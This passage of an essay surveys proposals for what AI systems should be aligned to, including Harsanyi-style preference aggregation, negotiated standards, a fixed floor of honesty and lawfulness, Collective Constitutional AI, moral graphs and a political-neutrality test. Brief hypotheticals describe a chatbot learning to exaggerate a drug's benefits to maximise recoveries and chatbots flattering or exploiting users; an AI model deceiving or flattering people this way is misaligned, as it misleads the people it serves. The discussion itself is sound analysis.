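Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue for a more modest target, that AI should meet the standards appropriate to its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a general-purpose assistant should do what a good assistant does. If someone is torn between two careers, a good assistant helps them make an informed choice without pretending to know which is better. It may also refuse to help a user harm somebody else.

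RLHF already works partly in this way, since raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than whether they would personally enjoy it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore treat raters' choices as evidence about the standard that AI should be aligned with.

Many AI researchers would instead have a system satisfy everyone's preferences added together. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi seems to support them. It assumes that each person and the AI choose rationally in a standard sense, that everyone has the same beliefs about the facts, and that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone else does. The AI's score for an outcome x must then be

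U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x)

where U₁(x) is how much the first person values the outcome, w₁ is that person's weight, and so on.

Suppose Ann scores one policy 0.9 and Ben scores it 0.2, while both score another policy 0.5. With equal weights, the first policy has the higher total, 1.1 to 1.0. If Ben's weight is 1.5 times Ann's, the second has the higher total, 1.25 to 1.2. The theorem does not specify the weights. Harsanyi argued separately for equal ones, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that comparing Ann's scores with Ben's needs a further moral argument. They also doubt that any company or government would have an incentive to build an impartial planner for all of humanity, and they warn that such a system would concentrate immense power.

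They propose instead that the people affected by each kind of system negotiate its standards. For example, most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories on request. Adding up their preferences would favour such a model, but a negotiated standard could give copyright holders a veto. Likewise, a developer judging whether content is harmful could give most weight to the people it would harm.

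This standard changes what representation requires. A small group might deserve a large say because a system affects it heavily, even if a proportional sample would barely include it. Fairness means setting terms that nobody could reasonably reject. Transparency still matters because developers must be able to justify those terms to each party.

Negotiations may fail, however. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a system could follow the standards people would reach if they bargained. People who disagree can use different systems when those systems have little effect on others. For systems that could do serious harm, they hope rivals will at least accept minimum safety rules. They also expect people to agree on rules more easily than on a scale for comparing everyone's preferences.

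If a standard depends on what people would agree to in an imagined negotiation, someone has to work out what that agreement would be. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) proposes that AI use less demanding methods to approximate a fair agreement when time or other resources are short. This is practical, but the approximation is a proxy, so a system could follow it faithfully and still do something the parties would have refused.

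### A floor that no vote can lower

Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, warn that even a successful negotiation may endorse harmful values if the participants hold them. They cite a survey in which fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe at work is never justifiable. A model that adapted to local practice might coach its users in bribery.

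They find similar problems in rich countries. In one survey, 68 per cent of Europeans agreed that bribery and connections are often the easiest way to get certain public services. This figure is weaker evidence about values, because people can think bribery works without approving of it.

Kazeev and Phan propose fixed limits on how an AI system may pursue its objective. The objective is competence, which means solving the user's problem and not merely pleasing them. The limits are accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and no gain in competence can justify breaking them. A model may therefore write a persuasive sales pitch but may not invent a customer's testimonial. If it can't give a useful answer within the limits, it should refuse.

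Honesty has to be a limit on what an AI system may do, because lies can have good results. Suppose that 70 per cent of patients recover if a chatbot tells them the truth about a drug, and 80 per cent recover if it exaggerates the benefits, because more of them take the drug. A system trained only to maximise recoveries would learn to exaggerate. If honesty were another quantity to weigh against recoveries, a large enough benefit would justify the lie.

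Above the floor, models can adapt in two ways. They can change surface details, such as language and date format. They can also change their advice when neither side of a dispute is objectively right, such as when cultures differ over how far people should rely on their families in old age.

Value representation therefore matters only above the floor. Kazeev and Phan want developers to check that a model stays above the floor for every demographic group, but fairness is not one of the floor's four parts. Transparency has a larger role, because developers would publish each version of the floor with their reasons and let outsiders challenge it.

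Critics may say this floor is itself a set of Western Enlightenment values presented as neutral. Kazeev and Phan concede that any defence they offer comes from a particular tradition, but they argue that each part of the floor can be judged by something other than popularity. The facts determine whether a claim is accurate, and results determine whether advice is competent. A model is honest if what it tells people matches its internal probabilities. Lawfulness depends on whether rules apply predictably to everyone.

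This reply is convincing for accuracy, because a vaccine's effect on measles does not depend on who asks about it. It is less convincing for lawfulness, since officials can apply an unjust law consistently.

The floor may also be too low. Kazeev and Phan say that commitments like theirs keep AI from endorsing caste segregation and domestic violence, but they also say that there is no external test for views about gender roles. In a country where the law lets employers reject women, a model could help an employer do so while remaining competent, accurate, honest and lawful. Kazeev and Phan would keep separate safety limits on lawful but harmful requests, but then those limits, rather than the floor, would have to prevent the discrimination. For the floor to exclude it, somebody would have to choose a principle of fairness to add.

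### Asking the public to write the rules

Another approach lets members of the public choose the principles. For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The organisers favoured rules with support across different groups of voters, then trained a model on them. In their tests, this model was less biased on the BBQ benchmark than one trained on Anthropic's own rules, and about as good at language and mathematics. Given BBQ's weaknesses, the lower bias score is weak evidence of fairness, but the other results suggest that public rules need not make a model less capable.

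In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that many of the rules were too vague to guide a model. One required the AI to be fun, another to always do the right thing, and a third not to give advice. People who voted for the same rule may also have understood it differently.

One proposal is to ask people how they make choices. It defines a value as a criterion that someone uses in choosing and that matters to them as more than a means to an end. A person picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second is a value, because it reflects what the person cares about in the friendship.

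Their method has three steps:

1. A chatbot interviews each participant about a difficult request, such as a Christian girl's question about whether to have an abortion.
2. It turns the participant's answers into a "values card", which lists what they would pay attention to in that situation.
3. Participants compare pairs of cards and say which value is wiser in that context.

The comparisons form a "moral graph", in which arrows lead from each value to wiser ones. One value counts as wiser than another if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other.

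The interviews are meant to get past political slogans. One participant's criterion was to encourage the girl to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Another's was to help her find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. A chatbot could follow both criteria in one answer, whereas the slogans "pro-choice" and "follow your religious leader" might conflict.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on a representative sample of 500 Americans, using three deliberately divisive requests. Afterwards, 89.1 per cent felt well represented, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if their own value was not voted the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often rose to the top, although nobody had labelled these women experts.

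These figures show that participants liked the process, but Klingefjord and colleagues left training a model for later work, so they did not test whether the process makes a better chatbot. A chatbot that interviews people may also influence what they say. As a standard, the method keeps a representative sample but does not simply adopt the most popular values. It also requires transparency, since users should be able to trace an answer back to the values behind it. Its test of fairness is whether people accept the process and the result.

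### Equal approval for political answers

In the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025), Jonathan Stray proposes a simpler test for political questions, called "maximum equal approval". Under this test, an answer is neutral if as many people as possible on each side say it fairly includes their perspective, and the percentage who approve is the same on both sides. Researchers can measure this with a survey.

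Suppose a chatbot could give any of three answers to a question about gun control:

| Answer | Approval among supporters | Approval among opponents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% |
| B | 60% | 60% |
| C | 80% | 65% |

Answer B is more neutral than answer A, which most opponents reject. But the definition also favours B over C, although C has more approval on both sides. This is another case of levelling down. A researcher could avoid it by allowing a small gap, but would then have to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

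Stray's test again measures fairness as a group statistic, using approval rates instead of error rates. It also requires each answer to represent both sides, so a chatbot could not pass by giving left-wing answers to half its users and right-wing answers to the rest. The definition does not include transparency, but outsiders could check the survey results only if the developer published them.

The test measures whether people feel represented, not whether an answer is true. If one side believes that vaccines cause autism, a chatbot might win that side's approval by making the claim sound better supported than it is. The test therefore suits disputes about values better than disputes about facts, but many political questions involve both.

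### Can a public procedure justify a contested answer?

Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov doubt that current methods can justify a chatbot's answers where reasonable people disagree about morality. According to the MINT research group's 2025 summary of their work, Schuster and Kilov examined crowdsourcing, RLHF and constitutional AI, which trains a model on written principles. They found that none of the three gives people enough reason to think that a controversial answer is correct, or gives the answer political legitimacy.

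For example, suppose 60 per cent of a panel want a chatbot to say that assisted dying is morally acceptable. Their vote does not show that they are right, and it gives the other 40 per cent little reason to accept a company's chatbot as an authority on the question.

Written principles also have the problem that somebody has to apply them. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) compares raters to judges, who must interpret vague laws and settle conflicts between them. If a patient asks about a frightening diagnosis, one rater may prefer the answer that reduces anxiety and another the answer that gives more information. The paper argues that raters have too much discretion and receive too little scrutiny. It warns of "alignment-washing", in which the process makes a model falsely appear ethical. A public vote on the principles would not prevent this if raters then decided which principle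 took priority.

Defenders of public procedures can reply that legitimacy does not require agreement. Citizens generally obey laws they voted against, partly because they can campaign to change them. Most participants in the moral-graph trial likewise accepted a result that did not always favour their own values. But 500 participants cannot consent for everyone else, and the public has no vote to remove a model's developer.

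A chatbot can avoid part of the problem by describing the main views on assisted dying without endorsing one. That is harder when it has to act. If a user asks for help finding a clinic, the chatbot must either help or refuse, and some people will reasonably object to either choice.

### Who builds AI and who profits from it

The AI researcher Pratyusha Kalluri argued in 2020 that people should ask how AI shifts power instead of whether it is good or fair. A tool for screening tenants might have representative data, equal error rates and published code, but it would still shift power to landlords, because it helps them choose tenants and gives tenants no similar help.

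In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) review 94 papers on value alignment. Of these, 91 per cent did not identify a group of people whose values AI should follow, 79 per cent neither defined nor described values, and 82 per cent used preferences as a stand-in for them. They think the field has borrowed from economics the idea that individuals try to maximise their own satisfaction.

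These percentages probably overstate how much the whole field relies on preferences. Smart and colleagues sampled papers published between 2016 and 2024 that cited four well-known works, most of them about training models on human feedback, so the sampled papers were likely to use preferences. About a quarter of the time, the people who classified the papers also disagreed on whether a paper defined values.

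Power is a smaller theme in the review, but Smart and colleagues cite critics who argue that financial incentives often turn alignment work into product development, and that talk of "misaligned" AI helps companies evade responsibility for the systems they build. They also report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models for its archives because the company claimed they were aligned with human values, although nobody had independently evaluated the claim.

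*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes fiduciary duties for developers whose users rely on an assistant over a long period. Such duties require someone in a position of trust, such as a trustee, to put another person's interests first. The paper places them on developers because developers choose every feature of an assistant and can change it later, and work on the assistant's behaviour alone does not constrain those choices. The duties might stop a company from redesigning a companion chatbot to exploit lonely users, but they would protect individual users, not other people whom the assistant harms.

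If an AI system is judged by its effect on power, representation requires giving people a share in decisions about the system, not just including them in its data. Fairness has to cover who profits from the system as well as who is harmed by its errors, and transparency has to cover ownership and contracts as well as the model.

Changing who holds power would still not determine how a system should behave. A chatbot owned by its users could flatter them, and a hospital run by its patients could buy a tool with the wrong target. But once somebody noticed the fault, those patients could insist on a correction, unlike the patients overlooked by the real health-care tool.
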